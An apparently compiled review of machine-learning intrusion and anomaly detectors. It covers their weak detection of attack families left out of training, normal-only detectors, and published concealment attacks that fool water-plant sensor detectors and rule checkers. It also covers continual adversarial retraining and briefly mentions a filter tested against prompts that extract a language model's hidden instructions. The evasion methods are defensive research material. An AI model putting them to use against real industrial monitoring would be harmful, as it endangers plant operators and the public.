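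Two of the four models use decision trees. The random forest combines the votes of 100 trees, while XGBoost builds 300 in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier trees. The other two are the small convolutional network from the first section's table and a small transformer, a neural network that weighs the features against one another. Zaro trained each model five times with different random seeds, which varied the training flows and, for the neural networks, the starting parameters. Zaro set every threshold to target a false-positive rate of 1%.

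Zaro measured robustness by altering known attacks with several methods and taking the lowest detection rate. The alterations at most roughly doubled a typical feature. To measure detection of new attacks, Zaro removed one attack family, retrained on the other five, and counted how many flows from the missing family the model flagged. The table gives averages over the five seeds.

| Test | Flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
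|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered known attacks | Varied by method | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| New: denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| New: distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New: port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| New: password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| New: botnet traffic | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
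| New: web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of the six new families | – | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The convolutional network caught at least 90.9% of altered attacks, but it caught no password-guessing flows when password guessing was left out of its training data. Averaged over the attack families, the gap between detection rates for altered attacks and for families left out of training ranged from 24 percentage points for the random forest to 72 for the transformer.

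Every model caught distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic. Zaro suggests that these resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in the training data. But the neural networks trained on distributed attacks still missed about 96% of the ordinary ones. An attack family's name is therefore a poor guide to how new it will be to a particular model.

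Zaro used an exact solver on a sample of flows and proved that at least 99.8% had no permitted change that would evade the tree models, so the gap does not come from a weak attack on those models. There was no such proof for the neural networks, so a better attack could lower their robustness scores and narrow their gaps.

The gap also depends on how large a change counts as realistic. In the earlier stress test with larger changes, the convolutional network flagged only 18.7% of altered attacks, below its 25.8% average for new families. Robustness therefore overstates the detection of new attacks only under some limits on the size of the changes.

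Zaro checked several other explanations. Denial-of-service flows dominate the robustness scores, but giving each attack family equal weight still left gaps of 23 to 66 points. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic left gaps of 29 to 62 points for the three models tested.

### Luck, rankings and imitation attacks

Some averages in the table combine results that were close to all or nothing. The transformer caught 88.2% of new botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of new port scans with two seeds and less than 26% with the other three. The botnet result is based on only 221 flows per seed, but there were more than 2,300 port scans.

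Whether a model caught a new attack family could depend on which examples of other attacks were in its training sample. Ordinary test scores did not reveal this, because the models had learned the known attacks almost perfectly with every seed. A developer who trained only one random forest might conclude that it catches most new port scans or that it misses most, depending on the seed.

Robustness was also a poor guide to which model would best detect new attacks. The tree models were more robust than the neural networks and detected more new attacks. But XGBoost was as robust as the random forest and detected only about half as many attacks from new families, while the transformer was more robust than the convolutional network and slightly worse on new families. With only four models, even the broad difference between tree models and neural networks could be due to chance.

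Zaro also tried to imitate new attacks by averaging the features of flows from two known families. The models flagged 71% to 95% of these hybrids, a far higher share than for most new families.

Zaro's two detectors trained only on normal traffic did no better. One was an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a flow from the rest. The other was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct harmless flows and flags those it reconstructs badly. At the same false-positive rate, the isolation forest caught an average of 10.5% of each attack family and the autoencoder 4.6%. Only port scans had much higher detection rates, at 61.0% and 17.9% respectively.

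Most attacks did look unusual to these detectors. A random attack scored higher than a random harmless flow about nine times in ten. But to raise an alert, an attack had to score higher than 99% of harmless flows, and many harmless flows also look unusual. The results were similar for XGBoost on new port scans, which outscored harmless flows 95% of the time, but fewer than 10% of them crossed the threshold. A study that reports only how well a model ranks inputs can make the model seem ready for new attacks even when an operator using it would miss nearly all of them.

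Zaro also trained the tree models to name each attack family and to flag any flow they could not confidently classify as harmless. This raised XGBoost's average for new families from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

### Results on other data

Zaro repeated the experiment on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds and without the transformer. The random forest caught 99.8% of altered attacks and 83.3% of new families, XGBoost 99.1% and 71.0%, and the convolutional network 96.3% and 28.5%. The gap between altered attacks and new families appeared with every seed, but for XGBoost it was much smaller than on the first dataset.

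Detection rates for the same attack family could differ widely between datasets. When password guessing was absent from their training data, the two tree models caught all of it in the second dataset, compared with 57.3% and 4.2% in the first. A detection rate measured on one network's traffic may therefore not hold on another's.

Both datasets are public benchmarks, and the attacks in both experiments changed feature values rather than packets. Zaro notes that larger neural networks might behave differently and draws no conclusions about the botnet and web attack families because they contain so few flows. The overall pattern is better supported than any single entry in the table.

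A study of web traffic more cleanly isolates the effect of leaving an attack family out of training. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) inserted real attack strings into ordinary web requests. They trained detectors to send suspicious requests to a slower, more thorough check, and set each detector's threshold so that it sent 5% of harmless requests to that check. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folder a website is meant to serve.

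The same path-traversal requests were tested on models that had trained on that attack family and models that had not. ModernBERT, a language model fine-tuned for the task, detected 99.8% of them when the family was in its training data and 55.4% when it was not. For a simpler model that counts short strings of characters, the figures were 97.3% and 2.1%. Since the requests were identical, the difference can't be due to one family being harder to detect than another.

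As in Zaro's study, chance had a large effect on the results. Over ten training runs, ModernBERT sent between 50% and 81% of the new path-traversal requests to the second check. It also gave 37% to 60% of them less than a 5% probability of being attacks, so an analyst who looked only at uncertain cases would not have seen them. Even the best run, which sent 81%, sent only 6% when the threshold was set to let 0.1% of harmless requests through to the second check.

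ModernBERT did much better on other families. On four of the seven, it came within two percentage points of Jev, a commercial model that succeeded on at least 97.6% of every family. Jev had not trained on the researchers' data, but its developer does not disclose what it did train on. That may include these public attacks, so Jev's success does not show that it can recognise new ones.

Results in other studies vary just as widely. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) held out 16 ransomware families, and its detector caught far more samples from some than from others. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a filter for prompts designed to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. It held out four families of such prompts in turn, and the filter caught an average of 99.98% of them without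 flagging any harmless prompts.

That result shows that detectors don't always fail on new families. But all four families had the same goal, and they may have resembled one another more than a port scan resembles password guessing. Each test also included only about 1,000 harmless prompts. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

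A detector can also reach a high detection rate on new attacks by flagging too much, so that rate means little without a false-positive rate. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), a random forest given very few labelled examples caught every novel attack in the test, but only 59.8% of its alerts were correct.

### Does adversarial training itself help with new attacks?

Zaro considers it an open question whether adversarial training would narrow the gap. It might widen the gap by raising the robustness score without changing detection of new families.

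The most direct evidence comes from *REPLICANT*, which tested its classifiers on three later years of Android apps without updating them. The average F1 score across the three years and seven classifiers was 26.7 without adversarial training, 27.8 after training on samples from separate optimisation, and 29.5 after training on the learned policy's samples.

The effect differed between classifiers. The random forest improved from 23.5 to 31.8, while a classifier trained by reinforcement learning fell from 36.0 to 33.8. The researchers think the altered samples made most of the classifiers slightly better at recognising later malware. They did not separate new malware families from new versions of old ones.

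The improvement is also small compared with the overall decline. In the first month of testing, the same classifiers had averaged 80.4 without adversarial training.

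## Can a detector trained only on normal data avoid the problem?

A detector trained only on normal data needs no examples of attacks, so its training set can't be missing any. If it has learned what normal traffic looks like, it should flag new attacks as well as old ones, because both look different from that traffic. The approach also suits systems for which attack data are scarce, such as water plants, where recording a real attack would risk damaging the plant.

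This works only if harmless inputs rarely look unusual and attacks always do.

### From a reading to a score

Many normal-only detectors, including one of Zaro's, use an autoencoder, which compresses each input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version:

score = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

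Here xᵢ is one of the n values in the input and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value.

Suppose a plant reports a pump's speed and the flow of water through it, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two numbers are normally almost equal. A very simple autoencoder could keep only their average and return it for both. For a reading of (0.60, 0.62), it returns (0.61, 0.61), so the score is 0.0001. If someone diverts water before it reaches the flow meter, the reading might be (0.60, 0.20). The autoencoder then returns (0.40, 0.40), and the score is 0.04.

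If the developer sets the threshold at 0.0009, the 99th percentile of normal scores, the detector raises an alert whenever speed and flow differ by more than 0.06. It catches the diversion even though its training data contained no diversions. But it would miss a pump running at twice its normal maximum, because a reading of (2, 2) has an average of 2 and so a reconstruction error of zero.

An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which splits a sample of the data at random values of random features until every input is alone. Outliers usually need only a few splits. The standard score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits an input needs and c is a typical number of splits, about 10.2 for trees built on 256 inputs. An input that needs 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of normal scores and that percentile is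 0.62, the detector flags any input that needs fewer than about seven splits.

Yuan and Wu also describe one-class models, which learn a boundary around the normal data. One version maps normal inputs into a sphere and scores each new input by its distance from the centre.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Any large network has many harmless oddities, such as rare backups and badly configured devices. This is why Zaro's isolation forest missed most attacks, even though the attacks generally looked unusual.

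The developer could add more unusual but normal examples to the training data, but then the detector may accept attacks that resemble them. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used data from 12 people with diabetes to study detectors that protect an automated system for recommending insulin doses. The attacker falsifies a patient's glucose readings so that the system predicts high blood sugar and recommends a dangerous overdose.

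One of the detectors, a one-class model, had 16.8% higher recall (the share of attacks it flagged) when trained on the three patients who were hardest to attack than when trained on all twelve. Its precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) hardly changed. Two of those three patients had the highest proportions of normal glucose readings in their groups. Training on many genuine high readings probably makes a detector more likely to accept a false one.

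The researchers chose only three patients, and they had to simulate the attack on everyone to find them. The choice of training data therefore depended on that attack, and a different one might have favoured other patients.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised the broader objection that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail. A normal-only detector has examples of only one class, so it can treat everything else as malicious only if its training data cover all harmless activity, and network traffic is too varied for that. An analyst also has to work out whether each unusual event is an attack, so false alarms waste time.

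The best reply is to use such detectors where normal behaviour varies little, which fits Sommer and Paxson's own advice to keep the task narrow. A water plant repeats the same operations, and its readings are physically related, as the pump's speed and flow are. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested an autoencoder trained on 14 days of normal data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore. It flagged 68% of the moments at which the testbed was under attack, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. Zaro's isolation forest had the same false-positive rate but a far lower detection rate. The two detection rates are not strictly comparable, since one counts moments and the other counts network flows, but the gap is wide enough to support the reply.

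Even a regular process sometimes behaves unusually. The WADI detector averaged its scores over 60 seconds to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. In a later live test, with a five-minute average and only 15 hours of training data, it still raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes, in seven hours of normal operation.

### Making an attack look ordinary

Attackers can also remove the difference that the detector looks for. David Wagner and Paolo Soto described this in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). The detectors they studied learned which short sequences of requests a program normally makes to the operating system. An attacker could add requests that had no effect, so that every short sequence in the attack also occurred in normal use.

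Prahlad Fogla and colleagues did something similar with network traffic in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006). Some detectors learned how often each byte value normally appears in a packet. The attacker could encode and pad the attack to match those frequencies.

In both cases, the attack has to look ordinary only in the features the detector measures. In the pump example, an attacker who controls the flow meter's report can keep diverting water and bring the score to zero by sending 0.60 instead of 0.20. In one respect this is easier than disguising malware, because changing the reading cannot break the attack when the damage to the plant does not depend on it.

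The simplest method is a replay attack, in which the attacker records normal readings and resends them later. It works badly if the attacker controls only some of the sensors. Replaying an old flow of 0.80 while the reported pump speed is 0.60 gives a score of 0.01, well above the threshold.

Erba and colleagues compared replay with two other methods. An attacker who knows the detector can find the reading with the largest reconstruction error, try other values from its normal range, and repeat until the alert disappears. An attacker who does not know the detector can train a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and use it to make abnormal readings look normal. The table gives the share of attack moments that the detector flagged on WADI and on BATADAL, a simulated water network.

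| Sensors the attacker controls | System | No concealment | Replay | Search using the detector | Attacker's own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | BATADAL | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| All | WADI | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| Those on one controller | BATADAL | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| Those on one controller | WADI | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Limiting the attacker helped against replay but much less against the other methods. On BATADAL, replaying only some of the 43 readings usually raised more alerts than leaving them all unchanged, until the attacker could replay about 40 of them. On WADI, changing the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors cut detection from 68% to 12%.

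The method that uses the attacker's own autoencoder is more worrying in practice, because it requires no queries or access to the alerts. An attacker who controlled all the WADI sensors could reduce detection to 24% with 16 hours of intercepted normal data. On BATADAL, the same method also worked against two detectors with different designs.

Erba and colleagues then tried both methods live on WADI with five physical attacks. The detector caught four of the five without concealment and none with it. The attacker could change every sensor, so the test does not show how well a more limited attacker would do. The researchers acknowledge that full authentication of sensor signals would eventually stop such attacks on the plant's network, though it would burden normal operation. If a detector keeps learning from live data, attackers can also compromise it by poisoning that data.

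### Getting past the rules as well

Plants usually have simpler defences too. SWaT, a water-purification testbed in Singapore, has 23 rules that relate its sensors to its valves and pumps. Under one rule, if a tank's level is at or below 500 millimetres, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later.

*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an attacker can get past such rules and a neural detector at the same time. The detector predicts the next readings from recent ones and raises an alarm when its accumulated prediction errors cross a limit. The attacker has full access to the detector and shifts each sensor reading by 1% or 10% in the direction that most misleads the detector. Some versions of the attack also change the reported states of valves and pumps.

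The rules caught 88% of the samples from the strongest version. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates, to find valve and pump states that would pass. The attacker needed to know only whether each candidate broke a rule. The results for SWaT were:

| Change to the data | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 86% | 96% |
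| Sensors by 1% | 52.4% | 53% | 62% |
| Sensors by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 28.8% | 84% | 12% |
| The same, adjusted to pass the rules | 39.6% | 76% | 14% |

The detector still flagged 76% of the attacks when its accuracy dropped to 39.6%. Accuracy fell mainly because the researchers also altered normal data, which caused many false alarms. False alarms do not hide an attack, but an attacker might still want them, since operators may stop trusting the detector.

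The 1% change to sensors is better evidence of concealment, because it raised the share of missed attacks from 14% to 47%. Jia and colleagues expect such small changes not to affect the rules, but they ran the rule test only on the version that also changed valves and pumps. On WADI, which had no rule checker, the 1% change lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 52.9% but recall only from 70% to 65%.

As a mitigation, they also trained two classifiers, a neural network and a random forest, to tell altered data from original data. On SWaT, both recognised 10% sensor changes almost perfectly after training on them, but did no better than guessing on 1% changes. When trained on the 1% changes, the random forest recognised all four kinds of alteration about 99% of the time, and the neural network between 78% and 99%. Teymourian and colleagues similarly found that training image classifiers on large changes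 left them vulnerable to smaller ones.

Jia and colleagues conclude that these attacks are hard to defend against without knowing their details. The random forest did better than that suggests, particularly on WADI, where its accuracy was at least 99% in every combination. But every test sample came from the same attack method as the training samples, and the attacker did not adapt to the new classifiers. The mitigation also requires attack samples, so the defence as a whole no longer relies on normal data alone.

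### Adversarial training without any attacks

Erba and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not apply to a detector trained only on normal data, because its training data contains no attacks to alter. Yuan and Wu say only that it is a challenge to create anomalies that would evade detection.

Part of adversarial training can still work when a detector learns only from normal data. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) altered normal images to make their reconstruction errors as large as possible, then trained an autoencoder to rebuild them well. They also added PrincipaLS, which limits the compressed version of each image to a few patterns learned from normal data. If the normal images are handwritten 8s, the autoencoder tends to rebuild everything as an 8, so any other digit has a large error.

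The table gives their results on MNIST, where one digit is treated as normal and the others as anomalies. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below that means the attack has reversed the ranking.

| What the attacker alters | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|
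| Nothing | 96.4% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| Normal images and anomalies | 5.1% | 35.7% | 70.6% |
| Normal images only | 16.7% | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| Anomalies only | 93.9% | 75.3% | 88.1% |

Adversarial training made the detector worse in the bottom row, which is the closest to evasion. Lo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to altered normal images. The pump example suggests why this could happen. A detector that learns to accept normal readings whose speed and flow have been pushed apart must tolerate a larger difference between them, which leaves more room for an attack.

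The result was similar on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made almost no difference when the attack changed only the anomalies, and PrincipaLS raised AUROC from 33.2% to 40.7%, still worse than guessing. Lo and colleagues prefer to judge defences by the attack on both normal and anomalous images because it is the strongest. That is reasonable if the attacker also benefits from false alarms, but it can make a defence look useful against evasion when it is not.

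### Inventing the missing anomalies

Another answer is to train on artificial anomalies instead of real ones. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari et al., 2025) starts with the name of the normal class, such as "screw", and finds related words such as "nail" or "broken screw". An image generator then turns normal pictures into pictures of those things, and a filter removes any that still look normal. *RODEO* then adversarially trains a classifier to separate the normal pictures from the generated ones.

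The generated anomalies have to resemble the real ones. Suppose normal inputs cluster around 0 and real anomalies around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the generated anomalies also cluster around 4, training puts the boundary at 2, and the detector misses about 7% of altered anomalies. If they cluster around 8, the boundary moves to 4 and the detector misses 69%. If they cluster around −4, the detector flags only inputs below −2 and misses practically all altered anomalies.

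Mirzaei and colleagues prove, for a similar model with any number of features, that the error grows as the generated anomalies move further from the normal data. They also show that anomalies generated in every direction can protect against the worst case if they are at the right distance. The developer therefore again has to guess what attacks will look like, which training on normal data alone was supposed to make unnecessary. Generated anomalies supply the second class that Sommer and Paxson found missing, but that class is limited to what the developer can imagine.

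The experimental results match the theory. Across six image datasets, the average AUROC under attack was 7.1% when the artificial anomalies were random noise, 36.5% when they were unrelated photographs, and 65.6% when they were RODEO's pictures. But on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of products and materials with and without defects, RODEO reached only 14.9%.

Scratches are not made to fool a camera, so someone attacking such a system must be able to alter the image before the detector receives it. The dataset is still a useful test because its anomalies are often small.

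Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) made their anomalies by distorting normal images directly in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*. Their method, COBRA, applies several distortions, such as blurring, rotating, and cutting and pasting, and discards results that still look normal. It then trains the detector to separate each image from its own distorted copy. On MVTec AD, the AUROC under attack was 75.1%. It fell to 10.8% without artificial anomalies and 12.9% with rotation alone, but was 70.8% with cutting and pasting alone. A pasted patch probably looks more like a product defect than a rotated image does.

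### Stronger attacks

The RODEO and COBRA tests on MVTec AD let the attacker change each pixel by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit to 8. Its method finds the region of a photograph that probably contains the product, distorts a small rectangle there, and trains a transformer to locate the distortion.

| Method | Limit per pixel | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, under attack |
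|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS | 2 | 63.6% | 24.4% |
| RODEO | 2 | 61.5% | 14.9% |
| COBRA | 2 | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| PrincipaLS | 8 | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| RODEO | 8 | 61.5% | 4.9% |
| PatchGuard | 8 | 88.1% | 71.1% |

The newer methods are a large improvement, although detectors without adversarial training reach more than 99% on unaltered images. At an AUROC of 71.1%, many altered defects still score below good products, so a threshold that flagged only 1% of good products might miss most altered defects.

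Some of the robust scores may be too high. COBRA's AUROC on photographs of carpet was 60.7% without an attack and 84.9% with one. The best possible attack could never raise the score, because the attacker could leave the images unchanged. The attack used in the test must therefore have been weaker than the best possible one on carpet, and it may have been weaker elsewhere too. AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it gave similar averages on MVTec AD, 77.0% and 74.8%, which is some reassurance, but neither was designed specifically for COBRA.

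An attack designed for a particular defence can do more damage than a standard one. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a detector that needs only a few normal images. The defence shifts images at random, so the attack averages its gradients over ten random shifts at every step. On most measures, this lowered the results by 5 to 10 points more than ordinary PGD did. With changes limited to 8 per pixel, AUROC was 67.1% on MVTec AD and 62.5% and 55.4% on two other industrial datasets, the last barely better than guessing.

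## Can the defender keep up by retraining?

A developer who cannot anticipate every attack can still respond when someone discovers a new one, by adding examples of it to the training data, retraining the detector, and deploying the new version. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the developer can do it and whether the new version still stops the old attacks.

### What keeping up would mean

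Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a precise definition of this goal, called continual adaptive robustness. They treat each attack P as a procedure that takes a model and a labelled input and returns an altered input. If T(P) is the time at which the defender discovers the attack, the attacks known at time t are

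K(t) = { P : T(P) ≤ t }

They measure a model h by its average loss when each input faces whichever known attack is worst for it:

L(h, t) = E[ max over P ∈ K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ]

The defender sets two limits on this loss, a strict one (δ₁) and a looser one (δ₂), along with a grace period Δt. If the defender has discovered any attack within the last Δt, the loss must be at most δ₂. Otherwise, it must be at most δ₁.

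For example, an operator might accept a 20% success rate for known attacks normally and 60% for two days after a new one is discovered. If researchers publish a new evasion method on Monday, the current detector must stop at least 40% of attempts. By Wednesday, its replacement must stop at least 80%, including attempts that use older methods.

The definition has two gaps. If new attacks appear more often than once every Δt, the defender is always in a grace period and never has to meet the strict limit. The grace period also starts only when the defender discovers the attack, which may be long after an attacker starts using it, so the definition, like the online-learning error bound, depends on someone noticing the attack. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits attacks that researchers publish or a security team finds, and that a defender would need good monitoring to recover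 from an unannounced attack.

A developer could retrain from scratch against every known attack each time a new one is discovered, but that requires a long grace period. Training once for general robustness and never updating avoids the delay, but the resulting model does not resist any attack very well, so the strict limit would have to be relaxed.

### How a model forgets

Continual robust training is a compromise between those two. The developer adversarially trains a model against the first known attack, then fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) whenever a new attack appears. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the initial training took 100 passes through the data and each update took 10.

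The experiment introduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 one after another. The first limits the total change across all pixels. The second, a spatial attack, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The third changes each pixel by at most 8/255, and the fourth alters colours. The table shows the model's accuracy under each attack when each update trained it only on the newest attack.

| Model | Combined change | Spatial | Per-pixel change | Colour | Worst of the known attacks |
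|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 69.70% |
| Updated on spatial | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 41.05% |
| Updated on per-pixel change | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.95% |
| Updated on colour | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |

The first update raised accuracy under the spatial attack from 2.08% to 54.5%. The next one reduced it to 11.17%, and the last to 3.93%, almost as low as before the model was trained on the attack. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An attacker whose method stopped working could try it again after two more updates.

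How much accuracy the model loses against an earlier attack depends on more than how long ago it was trained on that attack. Accuracy under the combined-change attack fell to 45.45% after the first update but rose to 70.53% after the second, although neither update included that attack. Training against small changes to every pixel evidently also helps against small combined changes, but not against shifted pixels.

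The usual remedy is replay, which means including old attacks in each update. The developer can alter each image with whichever known attack raises the loss most. This requires running every attack on every image, so updates slow down as the list grows, taking 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours in this sequence. A faster method, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, uses one attack per batch of images and more often chooses attacks against which the model does worst. Its updates took 2.3 to 2.4 hours each. After all four attacks, worst-case accuracy was 36.02% with the slower method, 29.44% with the faster one and 2.49% without replay.

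### Limiting how far an attack can move the scores

Dai and colleagues add a penalty to both the initial training and the updates. An image classifier computes a score for each class before it chooses one. The penalty, or regulariser, is the furthest that an attack can move those scores, averaged over m training images:

R(h) = (1/m) Σ max over x′ ∈ C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

Here C(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions that the attack allows, and ‖·‖₂ is straight-line distance. The developer minimises the adversarial loss plus λR, where λ sets the weight of the penalty R. Unlike the loss, the penalty compares the altered image's scores with the original's and ignores the correct label.

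A theorem motivates this choice. Suppose two attacks cause average losses L₁ and L₂ on the same model, with L₁ at least as large as L₂. Suppose also that the loss always lies between 0 and M₂, and changes by at most M₁ for each unit that the scores move. Then, for n randomly drawn inputs, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁(h) − L₂(h) ≤ M₁ · (1/n) Σ [d₁(xᵢ) + d₂(xᵢ)] + M₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

where d₁(x) and d₂(x) are the furthest that each attack can move the scores for x.

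The proof is short. If one attack can move the scores by at most 0.2 and the other by at most 0.3, the scores of the two altered images differ by at most 0.5, so their losses differ by at most 0.5M₁. Averaging over the inputs gives the first term. The second term accounts for the n inputs being only a sample. With 10,000 inputs, M₂ = 1 and ρ = 5%, the second term is about 0.014.

This gives limited protection against new attacks, because the developer can reduce d₁ directly, but d₂ depends on an attack that nobody has discovered yet. The theorem also limits only the difference between two losses. Even a useless model that gives every image the same scores has a difference of zero. Because both losses belong to the same model, the theorem does not directly cover forgetting, which involves a model before and after an update. Dai and colleagues list forgetting as future work.

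The usual loss measures do not satisfy both assumptions either. The standard training loss has no upper limit, and the error rate jumps when the predicted class changes. The case for the penalty therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

The results for CIFAR-10 were encouraging. With the penalty, the initial model classified 48.23% of images correctly under the spatial attack, which was not used in its training, compared with 2.08% without the penalty. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.17% to 89.43%, and the initial training took 17.17 hours instead of 8.68. The penalty also slowed forgetting. When each update used only the newest attack, the second update lowered accuracy under the spatial attack from 61.50% to 47.33%, a much smaller drop than without the penalty. The third update still lowered it to 25.77%.

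A wider test was less encouraging. Dai and colleagues trained models on the combined-change attack alone and tested them on twelve attacks, including simulated snow and image compression. A somewhat weaker penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 0.10% to only 5.94%, so an attacker who could choose among all twelve would still nearly always succeed until the developer updated the model.

Estimating the penalty with random noise takes less computation and worked about as well in the initial training. However, it often made the model less robust when used in the updates.

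### Updating or starting again

The next table compares updates with training from scratch on all four CIFAR-10 attacks. The totals for updates include the initial training.

| Method | Worst-case accuracy | Total hours | Hours to respond to the fourth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 37.44% | 61.09 | 61.09 |
| From scratch, all attacks averaged | 30.39% | 51.55 | 51.55 |
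| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 30.76% | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| Updates, worst attack for each image | 36.02% | 26.75 | 8.45 |
| Updates, one attack per batch | 29.44% | 15.69 | 2.34 |
| Updates, one attack per batch, with penalty | 34.92% | 26.86 | 3.35 |

Regularised updates came within 2.5 percentage points of the best result from training from scratch, in less than half the time. This comparison understates the time saved, because it counts only one run from scratch, and a developer who started again after every discovery would need several. Dai and colleagues estimate that one such sequence would take 44 hours from scratch and roughly 17 with updates.

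The penalty itself looks less impressive, because updating on the worst attack for each image did slightly better without it, in almost the same total time. The regularised version did respond faster to the fourth attack, and it was more accurate on unaltered images (87.62% compared with 83.64%). Small differences in total hours are weak evidence, because an appendix gives 11.15 hours for the regularised initial training instead of 17.17.

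Even the best of these models misclassifies more than 60% of images when an attacker can choose among four attacks that the developer already knows.

Updates worked less well on some other datasets, and the results depended heavily on which attack came first. ImageNette is a set of photographs in ten classes. All figures below are worst-case accuracies after the fourth attack.

| Dataset and first attack | Updates, one attack per batch | The same, with penalty | Updates, worst attack for each image | From scratch, worst attack for each image |
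|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, combined change | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, per-pixel change | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, combined change | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, per-pixel change | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, combined change | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, per-pixel change | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

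When training began with the combined-change attack, regularised updates on ImageNette ended almost 13 points below training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the regularisation penalty made the result worse. Dai and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 is too hard, since the models classify only 60% to 70% of its unaltered images correctly.

Starting with the per-pixel attack removed most of the disadvantage everywhere, and on CIFAR-10 the updated models did better than the ones trained from scratch. Only a developer who already knows several attacks can choose which to start with, and nobody yet has a good rule for choosing.

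The defender in these experiments can also run each new attack on every training image, which is a reasonable assumption when researchers publish the method. But a defender who catches a single evasive file may not know how to make more samples of the attack.

### When the old attacks are no longer available

Replay requires the developer to keep old attacks or recreate them. Dai and colleagues see little difficulty in this, because a defender who has learned how an attack works keeps that knowledge. But Zhou and Hua (2024) point out in *Defense without Forgetting* that privacy rules or legal restrictions may prevent a developer from using the earlier data, and that training on every past attack takes more computation as the list grows. Replay can be slow even when the developer has the data, as Li and colleagues found when they altered older malware files with MalGuise.

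Zhou and Hua's alternative is pseudo-replay, which uses the previous model as a record of what it learned:

1. Take samples of the new attack and disturb them with random noise, rotation, cropping, flipping and erasing, which partly breaks up the pattern of the attack.
2. Make further samples by blending pairs of attacked images.
3. Give both kinds of sample to the previous model and record its outputs.
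4. Train the new model to resist the new attack while reproducing those outputs.

They also train the new model to respond similarly to an attacked image and its disturbed version. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Joint training, which they use as a benchmark, trains on both kinds of data at once.

| Order of training | Tested on | Second stage only | Pseudo-replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
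| PGD, then FGSM | PGD | 17.14% | 43.00% | 42.56% |
| PGD, then FGSM | FGSM | 60.24% | 52.26% | 49.81% |
| PGD, then unaltered images | PGD | 15.19% | 41.21% | 44.86% |
| PGD, then unaltered images | Unaltered images | 83.59% | 77.02% | 72.58% |

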